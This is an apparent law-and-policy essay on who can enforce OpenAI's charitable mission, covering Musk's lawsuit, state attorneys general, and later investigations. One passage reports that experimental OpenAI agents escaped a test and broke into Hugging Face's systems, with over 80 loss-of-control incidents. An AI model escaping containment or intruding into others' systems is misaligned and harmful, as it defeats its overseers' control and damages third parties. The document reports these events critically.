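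A gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, so someone who gave OpenAI money in 2016 without conditions would have nothing to enforce. A donor whose gift does create a trust can enforce only the terms of that gift, not everything in the charity's certificate. The donor in *L.B. Research* could insist on a qualified surgeon but could not have sued over how UCLA ran its law school. A donor can therefore enforce OpenAI's mission only to the extent that the terms of the gift include it.

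### People with a special interest, and relators

*Holt* did not define a "special interest", and later courts have worked it out case by case. Roughly, the plaintiff's stake has to differ from the general public's. A resident of an almshouse that is about to close might qualify. OpenAI's intended beneficiaries are all of humanity, so hardly anyone can say that a breach affects them differently from everyone else. OpenAI's employees or users might try, but an employee's stake is usually a job and some shares, which have little to do with the charitable purpose.

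A relator doesn't need a personal stake. With the attorney general's permission, the relator brings a case on the public's behalf and normally pays for it, while the attorney general keeps the final say. This lets a state with few lawyers use private money and effort, and lets the attorney general turn away plaintiffs with bad motives. But a relator can't sue if the attorney general would rather leave the charity alone. After Bonta's office declined to join his case, Musk had to rely on his own standing as a donor.

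### Musk's suit before trial

Musk filed his federal suit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman on 5 August 2024, and later added Microsoft. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had breached it by becoming a closed, profit-making business. He had given about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent, which he kept paying for more than two years after he left the board.

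Plaintiffs who want an injunction before trial normally have to show that they are likely to win. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk an injunction in March 2025 because she considered the existence of a trust a "toss-up". Fortune (2025) reported that she indicated the whole case would depend on that question. Musk's lawyer accepted her offer of a fast trial in autumn 2025, but the trial took place in spring 2026.

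The judge narrowed the case in the following weeks. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* reports that she dismissed Musk's claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract, but let most of the suit continue. She also dismissed a claim for breach of fiduciary duty. Directors owe that duty to the corporation, so the claim ordinarily belongs to the nonprofit, and only someone entitled to act for it can sue. Musk had resigned from the board in February 2018. The judge wrote that because he had not been directly affiliated with OpenAI for years, any standing he had must come "from an interest in OpenAI's assets".

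Four days after that ruling, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Musk's lawyers called this a "cosmetic restructuring" and continued.

### The order of January 2026

OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, arguing that no reasonable jury could find for Musk. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 15 January 2026. Her order is the fullest discussion by a court so far of who can sue over OpenAI's mission, and it addresses three objections.

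OpenAI first argued that California had never adopted the third Restatement's rule that settlors may sue. *Holt* had relied on the second Restatement, which excluded them. The judge answered that California courts regularly follow the updated version, and that *L.B. Research* had let a donor sue before the third Restatement appeared. She found that Musk had standing both as the settlor and through his special interest in the trust. I think she is probably right about where California law is heading, but she is a federal trial judge interpreting state law, and California's Supreme Court has never decided the question.

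OpenAI's second objection was that Musk had not given it the money himself. At first he paid through YC.org, a charity that received gifts for OpenAI while OpenAI waited for its tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money. The donor can then advise the fund on which charities should get it, but the fund doesn't have to follow the advice. OpenAI relied on a 2022 federal appeal, *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which the court held that a donor to one of these funds had no standing to challenge its fees.

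The judge distinguished *Pinkert* because that donor had kept no right to advise on fees, whereas Musk had kept and used a right to advise on where his money went. Nobody could identify an instance in which an intermediary had failed to pass his money on. She added that the opposite rule would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. That is a good practical reason, since many wealthy Americans give through intermediaries. OpenAI's argument still has some force, because it is odd for someone to attach binding conditions to money that legally belongs to Fidelity.

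OpenAI's third objection was that Musk had given for its general purposes. Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that these conditions merely repeated what it already was. The judge held that a condition can match a charity's own mission and still bind it, much as a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" creates a trust even though the hospital already does research. Whether Musk had actually set the two conditions was disputed, so she left that question for trial.

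The ruling on standing was therefore partly provisional. Musk could sue as a settlor only if he had created a trust, which required his gifts to carry those terms.

In a footnote that may matter more to other plaintiffs, the judge rejected OpenAI's argument that section 5142 did not apply to a Delaware corporation. The judge reasoned that it applied because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, has its main office there, and had allegedly breached its duties there. The footnote concerns only who may sue, but the same reasoning would help anyone asking a court to apply California's trust theory to OpenAI's general funds.

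### What the evidence showed

The order also made public much evidence that the attorneys general's private reviews had not. In September 2017 Musk told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for their startup. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman gave a similar assurance, but that November he wrote in his private notes that if they became a "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit" from Musk.

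Other evidence was awkward for Musk. He had himself proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow", and he testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being swindled.

The judge allowed a trial on the claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties. In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The judge dismissed a separate unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft because Musk had no evidence that the company had received any benefit directly from him.

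### What Musk asked for

If a court finds a breach of charitable trust, it normally restores the property to the charity. A donor who gave money for the public's benefit has no obvious right to get it back, let alone to collect the profits. Musk wanted the defendants to give up $134 billion, about 3,500 times what he had donated. In April 2026 he amended his demands so that any damages would go to OpenAI's nonprofit, and he asked the court to remove Altman from its board. OpenAI (2026) opposed the change in a filing dated 10 April, 17 days before the trial began.

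The amendment made the remedy fit the claim much better and made the case look more like one an attorney general might bring. But Musk would still have chosen the remedy, and no public official would have been answerable for it.

On 16 April the parties accepted the judge's proposal to try liability separately from remedies, with the jury in an advisory role (Berg 2026, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*). An advisory jury gives the judge its view of the facts, but the judge makes the decision.

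### The trial and the verdict

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April and covered three claims: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and Microsoft's alleged help with the breach. More than 20 witnesses testified over 11 days, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations carried no conditions. In closing, Sarah Eddy said that any trust had ended in September 2020, when Musk stopped contributing, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. If she meant that a donor's terms lapse when the gifts stop, the argument is weak, because they don't. It would be stronger if she meant that OpenAI had by then spent all of Musk's money as he intended.

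On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late on the trust and enrichment claims. The claim against Microsoft depended on the trust claim, so it failed too. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict immediately and dismissed the claims. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. She also ended the hearings on remedies, which had already begun.

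No court has decided the merits. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether anyone had profited unfairly. Nor did they reach OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", which would have barred Musk's claims because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. That defence fits a charity case badly because, if the trust was real, the public would have lost its protection over the donor's bad behaviour.

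Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask Judge Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal at once, because other claims in the suit, including antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims, were still waiting for trial. The jury's verdict was advisory, and Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes Shari Diamond, a Northwestern law professor, as saying that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The appeal judges would therefore review Gonzalez Rogers's own decision and reasons.

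### How the time limits work

Musk had three years to bring the trust claim, as Fortune (2026) reported, and two years to bring the claim for unjust enrichment. Each period starts only when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or reasonably should have discovered it. Since Musk sued on 5 August 2024, his trust claim was in time only if he could not reasonably have discovered the breach before 5 August 2021.

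OpenAI's creation of its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 shows how much the starting date matters. These are the results for three possible dates:

| When Musk should have discovered the breach | Three years ended | Suit of 5 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2019, when OpenAI announced the subsidiary | 11 March 2022 | Almost two years and five months late |
| September 2020, when he wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" | September 2023 | Almost a year late |
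| January 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion | January 2026 | In time |

Musk argued that the date was 2023. He said OpenAI had changed gradually, and that its announcements hid how high the profit cap was and how much it had moved out of the nonprofit. In the January order, the court found no evidence that Altman had told him either. But Altman had sent him draft terms for the subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. On the day of the announcement, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. These exchanges help explain why the jurors thought he knew enough to start asking questions well before August 2021, although they did not have to name a date.

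California's attorney general has much longer to sue, because section 12596 of the Government Code allows ten years from when the claim accrues for a suit to enforce a charitable trust or recover charitable property. Even if that period began on 11 March 2019, it would run until 11 March 2029, so this limit does not yet prevent Bonta or his successor from suing over the 2019 transfer. Such a case would still be difficult, because Bonta chose not to oppose the recapitalization that replaced the 2019 structure.

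The longer ten-year limit also makes relator status more valuable, because it would probably apply to a relator's suit, which is in substance the attorney general's. If Bonta had agreed in 2025 to let Musk sue on the public's behalf, Musk might not have lost for filing too late.

Musk complained after the verdict that it rewarded people who loot a charity and keep it quiet for a few years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The discovery rule largely answers this, because the limitations period does not run until a plaintiff could reasonably have discovered the looting. His complaint is stronger when a charity changes gradually and in public. Each step may look too small to justify a lawsuit, and by the time the pattern is obvious, the first and most important step may be too old to sue over.

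### Should more people be able to sue?

The best argument for wider standing is that an attorney general may not act, or may act only in private. Musk's suit forced OpenAI's leaders to hand over their emails and notes and answer questions under oath. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, told Piedmont Exedra that OpenAI won but left the "worst documentary evidence about its governance" in the public record. An attorney general or a future director can still use that evidence.

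Musk is also a good example of what the narrow rules are meant to prevent. In 2023 he started xAI, a for-profit company that competes directly with OpenAI. Any injunction that delayed OpenAI's fundraising would have helped xAI, whether or not it helped the public. OpenAI has accused him of a years-long campaign of harassment that included a sham takeover bid, and the judge found those counterclaims strong enough to proceed, as PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed* reported. Sending the damages to the nonprofit removed one of his possible motives, but xAI would still gain from a weaker OpenAI.

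But people without a strong private motive rarely pay for a lawsuit of this size. The nonprofits that petitioned Bonta had a better claim to speak for the public than Musk did, but section 5142 gave them no standing. Denying standing to all donors because one of them is a competitor would also be a mistake, because the university in *L.B. Research* could then ignore its promise about a professorship unless a state official chose to enforce it.

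A more careful rule could let private plaintiffs sue only for remedies that go to the charity, and require a judge to screen each case early for conflicts of interest. That would let groups like the San Francisco Foundation's coalition sue when an attorney general declines to act. Charities would face some added legal fees, and a determined competitor could still fund a sympathetic plaintiff. Legislators would have to decide whether that risk is worse than leaving only two outside officials able to sue a charity of OpenAI's size over its mission.

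## What have the attorneys general done since approving the deal?

By the autumn of 2026 both attorneys general were investigating OpenAI again, and on 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued it. He used laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business in the state. He did not accuse the nonprofit of breaching its charitable trust, though he is one of the few people with standing to bring that claim.

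### Which promises has OpenAI kept?

Much of the supervision under the 2025 agreements happens in private meetings, so outsiders can check only the promises that have a public result. The easiest to check is the promise to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that in January 2026 the nonprofit still shared all but one of its directors with the company. In July two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined only the nonprofit's board on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline.

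OpenAI therefore kept this promise, but the appointment barely changed the overlap between the two boards. Eight of the nonprofit's nine directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the recapitalization, and nine of its eleven did by October 2026. Christiano's access to the charity's papers and his right to sue as a director may matter more than his vote. Until September, Kolter was the only director with the right to sue who was not also on the company's board.

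The PBC's first annual report on its progress towards the mission was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not yet published it when Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreements in September. The memorandum leaves the report's contents open, so the coalition set out what it thought they should be. Without set requirements, OpenAI could publish the report on time and still tell the public very little.

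The Safety and Security Committee passes the memorandum's only test of independence because its chair, Kolter, is not on the PBC's board. It is much less certain that the committee supervises the company effectively. In September, the Not For Private Gain coalition saw "early warning signs" that the nonprofit was not overseeing the PBC as closely as the agreements intended, and thought the nonprofit might lack the staff and access to do so. The coalition acknowledged that much of the relevant information was not public.

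An incident in July 2026 gave these doubts more weight. Experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it days later. The committee could hardly have stopped an escape that OpenAI itself hadn't noticed. But its task covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it could have asked beforehand whether the tests were secure, though outsiders can't tell whether it did.

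### The critics' report card

In October 2026 critics published the *OpenAI Report Card* to mark the deal's first anniversary. The *Report Card* assesses OpenAI's conduct against the law and the memorandum. It is probably the work of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups that wants an independent charity to control the nonprofit's assets, because it mentions a letter its writers sent Bonta in May 2026, and the Economic Security Project has published a press release about a letter to him from the coalition.

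On control of the business, the critics concluded that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements" but not the intent. They said the timing of Christiano's appointment, amid an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices, made it closer to a "PR move" than to proactive governance. That may be true, but the memorandum set only a deadline, and a director has the same powers whatever the reason for the appointment.

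Their evidence about conflicts of interest is more serious, and much of it comes from documents that Musk's lawsuit made public. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. OpenAI has also been negotiating to buy power from Helion Energy, a fusion company in which Altman has a stake worth about $1.7 billion. Altman's holdings in roughly nine companies that deal with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, is chief executive of Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners.

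The holdings alone do not prove the pattern of self-dealing that the critics allege. Delaware law allows a company to do business with its directors' other companies if the terms are fair, or if directors with no stake approve the deal after full disclosure. The contracts also belong to the business, not the charity. If OpenAI overpaid Cerebras, the nonprofit would lose money as a shareholder, and an attorney general could ask why the nonprofit's directors had allowed it. To win, the attorney general would need to know the price, who voted and what alternatives OpenAI had considered.

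The card is less reliable on safety. It suggests that OpenAI removed safety from its mission in the restructuring, but the article it cites, Fortune (2026), is about the wording of a tax return, not the nonprofit's certificate. The critics also write that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but elsewhere on the card they say the same four closures took place over roughly two years, which would put some of them before the deal. Their point about the Preparedness team is better supported, because OpenAI closed it shortly before the Hugging Face incident.

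OpenAI does not seem to have answered the report card directly. After the incident, it asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to strengthen SB 53, the state's AI safety law, with shutdown controls and independent audits. The critics replied that OpenAI's own reforms were still voluntary.

### Investigations and subpoenas

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta's announcement came a day after reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own inquiry. On 14 October the commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

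In August, before California acted, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI for records about the intrusion, defining "OpenAI" to include the nonprofit. The subpoena relies on section 8-19-9 of the Code of Alabama, part of the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Alabama has no special authority over OpenAI's charitable assets, but it did not need any to demand these records.

Delaware followed in the autumn. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that the state's Department of Justice had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, a year after Jennings let the restructuring go ahead. It is unclear whether she is investigating OpenAI as a charity she supervises or as a business that may have misled consumers. In a charity investigation, she could ask what the nonprofit's directors knew and whether they put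 the mission first. The answers might also show whether OpenAI had kept the conditions of her Statement of No Objection. A consumer investigation would focus on what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He announced the suit in the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

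Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on what a judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. If the judge instead counted one violation for every customer OpenAI misled, a million customers would mean $2.5 billion for each defendant.

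OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. In the complaint, however, Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

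Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

### Why consumer law?

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance (an interference with rights that a community shares). In the opening paragraphs, the Attorney General describes OpenAI as "a leading artificial intelligence business" and argues that AI companies must act safely "like any business". These paragraphs do not mention the California memorandum or OpenAI's mission.

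Bonta's main accusation would still fit a case about the mission. When he accepted the recapitalization, he said his office had secured concessions that ensured "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Department of Justice. Thirteen months later he wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If the PBC's directors went ahead with unsafe tests for the sake of growth, they broke the mission-only rule on safety.

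The memorandum also requires OpenAI to give Bonta's office timely information for their regular meetings. Withholding details of dangerous incidents could breach that duty, although OpenAI might argue that a subpoena is a separate process in which it can raise legal objections.

An attorney general would still have good reasons to begin with consumer law. It lets Bonta sue the PBC itself, which ran the tests, while a case based on the memorandum or the PBC's certificate would probably have to go through the nonprofit. Consumer law also avoids the dispute over whether California or Delaware law governs OpenAI's charitable assets, because Bonta is suing over business practices in California.

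The facts are easier to prove too. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta can compare OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards with what it did, and he does not have to show that anyone intended to deceive. In a charity case, he would have to persuade a judge that the directors had been disloyal to a mission as broad as benefiting all of humanity, and OpenAI could ask why he had accepted the same structure a year earlier.

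The nuisance claim looks weaker because much of the danger Bonta describes is the risk of future attacks, and OpenAI can argue that it has since tightened its testing. But the claim suits the remedy he wants, because a judge who finds a continuing nuisance can order OpenAI to end it without calculating damages for each past harm.

However, any consumer law penalty against the OpenAI Foundation would come out of charitable assets, which Bonta's office is supposed to protect. A court could avoid most of this loss by making the PBC pay, but the foundation would still bear part of it as a shareholder.

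Winning the case also might not change how the nonprofit supervises the business. A judge could order safer testing but leave the same nine people on both boards. Pusateri's complaint about being singled out would be weaker in a charity case, because other laboratories' failures would not excuse OpenAI's directors from a duty to their own charity. Bonta could perhaps add a charity claim later. California courts allow plaintiffs to use the ban on "unlawful" practices to enforce other laws, so he might argue that a breach of charitable duties was itself unfair competition.

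### The charity-law remedies

Bonta and Jennings can still bring a charity case. These are the main remedies they could ask for:

| Remedy | What the attorney general would have to prove | Main difficulty with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting: the charity must explain what it received and how it used it | That there is good reason to question how it has handled charitable assets | The offices can already demand many of the same records |
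| Injunction: a court orders the directors to act or to stop | A breach of duty, or a real threat of one, that money could not repair | The judge has to define what safe conduct requires |
| Removal of directors under section 5223 of California's Corporations Code | Fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or a breach of directors' duties | The section was written for California corporations |
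| Recovery of misused assets | A breach, the amount the charity lost, and who caused the loss or received the money | Bonta's allegations are mainly about danger to outsiders |
| Dissolution | Serious abuse of the corporation's powers or failure to carry out its purposes | Delaware created the corporation, so its courts would probably have to decide |

Removing directors would address the critics' main complaint most directly. Section 5223 lets California's attorney general ask a court to remove a director and bar that person from re-election for a time. OpenAI would certainly argue that Delaware law governs who may sit on a Delaware corporation's board. Delaware's provision, section 225(c) of its General Corporation Law, is harder to use because it requires a felony conviction or an earlier judgment that the director was disloyal, and only the corporation or someone suing on its behalf can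 apply.

Proving a breach of duty would be difficult under any of these remedies. Delaware courts hold directors liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders of an ice cream maker sue over a deadly listeria outbreak because the board had allegedly made no effort to monitor food safety. OpenAI has a safety committee, so an attorney general would probably have to show that its directors knowingly ignored warnings. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" before the attack. If employees missed the signs, or never told the board, the directors probably did not act in bad faith.

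Investigating before bringing a charity claim makes sense because emails and testimony from the consumer case could show what the directors knew. California's ten-year limit on bringing such a claim leaves plenty of time to use that evidence.

An attorney general could more easily justify recovering assets over a contract such as the one with Cerebras than over the Hugging Face incident. The attorney general could try to compare the contract price with what other suppliers charged, and the directors who stood to gain might have to prove that the deal was fair. Any money recovered would still most likely go back to the PBC, which made the contract, and the nonprofit would benefit only through its shares.

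Bonta can ask OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to other nonprofits, but if OpenAI refused, he would have to prove his case to a judge. Critics have sometimes overstated these powers. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* asserts that he can require the transfer. Dissolving the nonprofit could have a similar result under its certificate, but it would not shut down ChatGPT, since the PBC is a separate corporation. A court would probably try every milder remedy before ordering dissolution.

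An accounting seems the most realistic first step. It would not require a judge to decide what benefits humanity, and it could show how the nonprofit has used its money and its right to the PBC's staff and technology. The attorneys general may already have much of this information, but a court-ordered accounting could make more of it public.

### The planned share offering

OpenAI filed confidentially in 2026 to go public, at a reported valuation of $852 billion. Days later, 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data practices and the protection of children, according to Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. New York subpoenaed records on advertising, health data and OpenAI's treatment of minors and older people. OpenAI said it was cooperating. By mid-November, at least eight states had sued over harm from ChatGPT. Florida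 sued first, as its Attorney General announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

Neither Bonta nor Jennings appears to have announced a review of the offering itself. Critics have turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public share sales. In July, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026), written by two members of EyesOnOpenAI, urged the SEC to get involved. Ten state attorneys general separately asked it to examine Altman's business dealings before the offering. The SEC can require OpenAI to tell investors about conflicts of interest and the nonprofit's powers, but it does not enforce charitable purposes.

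Under the 2025 agreements, the offering would require 21 days' notice to the attorneys general only if it involved certain changes. Companies often rewrite their certificates of incorporation before going public, and Bonta and Jennings would be entitled to notice if OpenAI's new version materially reduced the nonprofit's Class N rights. If OpenAI didn't reduce those rights materially, it could probably sell a minority of its shares without giving notice. Bonta's office could still ask about the plans at its quarterly meetings with the PBC's senior staff.

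## Are state attorneys general suited to guard a mission owed to humanity?

Jennings and Bonta have several advantages over everyone else who has tried to hold OpenAI to its mission. Voters elect both and can replace them. They can demand documents before suing, as the California Attorney General did in September 2026. Neither owns a rival AI company, and any charitable assets they recovered would go back to charity. They also don't need a donor to complain first. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings opened her review in response to news of OpenAI's first plan.

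State attorneys general are independent of donors, which matters more as a charity ages. *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), written by officials who regulate charities for the states and the Federal Trade Commission, points out that once a donor has died, almost nobody except an attorney general can enforce the terms of the gift. OpenAI's purpose has no end date, so it may need a guardian that outlasts all its donors.

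### Staff and money

Most states employ very few people to oversee charities. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016), by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute, was the first systematic study of the offices responsible. It drew on the laws of 56 states and territories, a survey of the offices, and interviews with officials at 39 of them. The study's data, from 2013 and 2014, showed about 355 lawyers and other staff in 48 jurisdictions. Nearly a third of these jurisdictions had less than one full-time post, just over half had fewer than three, and only 19 percent had ten or more.

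Much of these offices' work is unlike supervising OpenAI. When the researchers asked officials about their most common areas of enforcement, 62 percent named fundraising abuses and 36 percent governance. Only 14 percent of attorney general offices required notice when a charity amended its certificate, as OpenAI did in 2020. The researchers promised anonymity, so their figures do not show how many people worked on charities in Delaware or California. They also did not ask how often each office sued.

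Each official's workload has probably grown since then. Atkins and colleagues report that state resources have stayed largely static, while the federal government granted tax exemption to more than 300,000 new charities from 2020 to 2023. If the states still had 355 officials, that would be about 850 new charities per official. In a follow-up brief, the Urban Institute found that an office's staffing was related to how much outreach and enforcement it did.

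The two offices that supervise OpenAI have partly overcome this problem by hiring help. Jennings brought in independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and Bonta also had advisers. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed, Bonta and his successors can also choose experts to review certain major changes at OpenAI and bill the nonprofit for their reasonable costs. The nonprofit has assets of about $167 billion, so it could afford even a very expensive review.

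But the right to charge costs covers only the changes that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control. It does not cover regular meetings with OpenAI or investigations like the one into the Hugging Face incident, which California has to staff itself. California has managed this so far, and the title page of its November 2026 complaint names eight lawyers besides Bonta, more people than most states had for all their charity work in 2013 and 2014. Delaware has only about a million residents and would find it harder to assemble such a team, though states often share the work. In 2015, for example, the Federal Trade Commission and 58 state agencies together sued a group of sham cancer charities that had taken more than $187 million from donors.

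### The Hershey Trust

Even a well-staffed office may protect the wrong people. The best-known example concerns a school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania, the company town that the chocolate maker Milton Hershey built around his factory. Hershey and his wife endowed the school in 1909, and in 1918 he added most of his fortune, including control of the chocolate company. In 2002 the school's trust still had 52 percent of its assets in Hershey Foods, and it held 31 percent of the company's stock and 77 percent of the votes.

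This was a risky way to invest a charity's money. Evelyn Brody's *Whose Public?* reports that an official in the attorney general's own office suggested in December 2001 that the trust diversify. The following July, the trustees announced that they might sell the whole company. Residents put up "Derail the Sale" signs, and workers feared for their jobs.

Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was then the Republican candidate for governor, asked a court to block any sale it had not approved. He argued that his office had to protect the public from the "social and economic disadvantages" a charity's activities might cause. Judge Warren Morgan granted a temporary injunction on 4 September. He accepted that a sale would probably cost jobs, and wrote that property given to charity is "in a measure public property".

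The trustees appealed, arguing that Fisher had no authority to block a lawful sale on the public's behalf. *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002) upheld the injunction without deciding that question. The ruling had little practical effect because the trustees had voted 10 to 7 the night before to abandon the sale. They turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum company Wrigley, which had promised to preserve jobs. The legislature passed a law requiring charities to consider the effect on the community before such a sale, and ten trustees resigned. Fisher's campaign advertisements credited him with saving 6,000 jobs, but he lost the election.

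The children at the school had little to gain from blocking the sale. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Klick and Sitkoff (2008) estimate that blocking it destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. They also report that the share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the plan and fell to $65 after the trustees dropped it. If the loss fell evenly on all shares, the school lost more than $800 million.

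Fisher had a better case than these figures suggest. The school already had about $850 million in income that it had not managed to spend, so its pupils might never have noticed the difference. Hershey had also cared about the town. He kept control of the company all his life, and his deed of trust gave preference to children born in three nearby counties. But he gave the money to the school, and nothing in the deed directed the trustees to keep the company. One appeal judge dissented, arguing that an attorney general's concern for the public must be tied to what the donor wanted. That limit is sensible, because without it an attorney general could oppose any OpenAI decision that eliminated jobs in San Francisco, even one that clearly served the mission.

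### California's interest in OpenAI

Brody calls this habit of treating a charity's assets as belonging to the place where it is located parochialism. Her other examples include the Terra Foundation, which ran an art museum in Chicago. The Illinois attorney general intervened when the foundation considered moving to Washington. The settlement kept the collection in Illinois for 50 years, although the foundation's certificate had no geographic limit, and the museum soon announced that it would close anyway. In 2004 Missouri's attorney general reviewed the $1.6 billion Kauffman Foundation in Kansas City. He found no geographic limit in its articles either, but recommended that it not move its headquarters without a public meeting and a unanimous board vote.

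Brody had advised some of the Terra Foundation's directors, and she concedes that a few well-publicised cases may not be typical. But like OpenAI's case, each involved a rich charity and a great deal of press attention.

The California memorandum has some of the same features. Six of its nine recitals, the introductory clauses that explain why the parties are making an agreement, are about OpenAI's ties to California. According to these six, OpenAI generates "thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars of positive economic impact" there each year, and will keep hiring, expand its offices and produce "material local and state tax revenue". The word "humanity" appears once in the document, in a recital about the talent and ideas OpenAI has found in California.

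Recitals do not normally create duties, so California could not sue OpenAI for hiring too slowly. OpenAI's promise to keep both headquarters in the state has more force, but the California Attorney General's Office accepted that the mission and the directors' legal duties take priority over it. Fisher, by contrast, had asked a court to put the community's interests ahead of an investment decision the trustees were entitled to make.

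There is also a legitimate reason to want OpenAI to stay in California: if the attorney general is the mission's main guardian, keeping the charity within reach helps the mission. California's authority over the nonprofit depends on the nonprofit doing business or holding assets in the state, and a company with its head office in San Francisco is easier to investigate than one in Texas or Dubai. But the memorandum does not give this reason, and its references to jobs and taxes suggest that the state had other motives.

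The danger is greatest when the mission would cost California money. Suppose the nonprofit's board decided that a smaller, slower OpenAI would be safer for the world. According to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, OpenAI helped drive a boom that has sent a surge of technology company money into the state's treasury. A governor or legislature short of revenue would not welcome the board's decision, and an ambitious attorney general might not defend it. Delaware also earns a large share of its revenue from companies that incorporate there, and would rather not frighten them away.

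So far these reasons have not led either state to be lenient with OpenAI. Bonta sued the company a year after signing the memorandum, and Jennings is investigating it.

### Elections and lobbying

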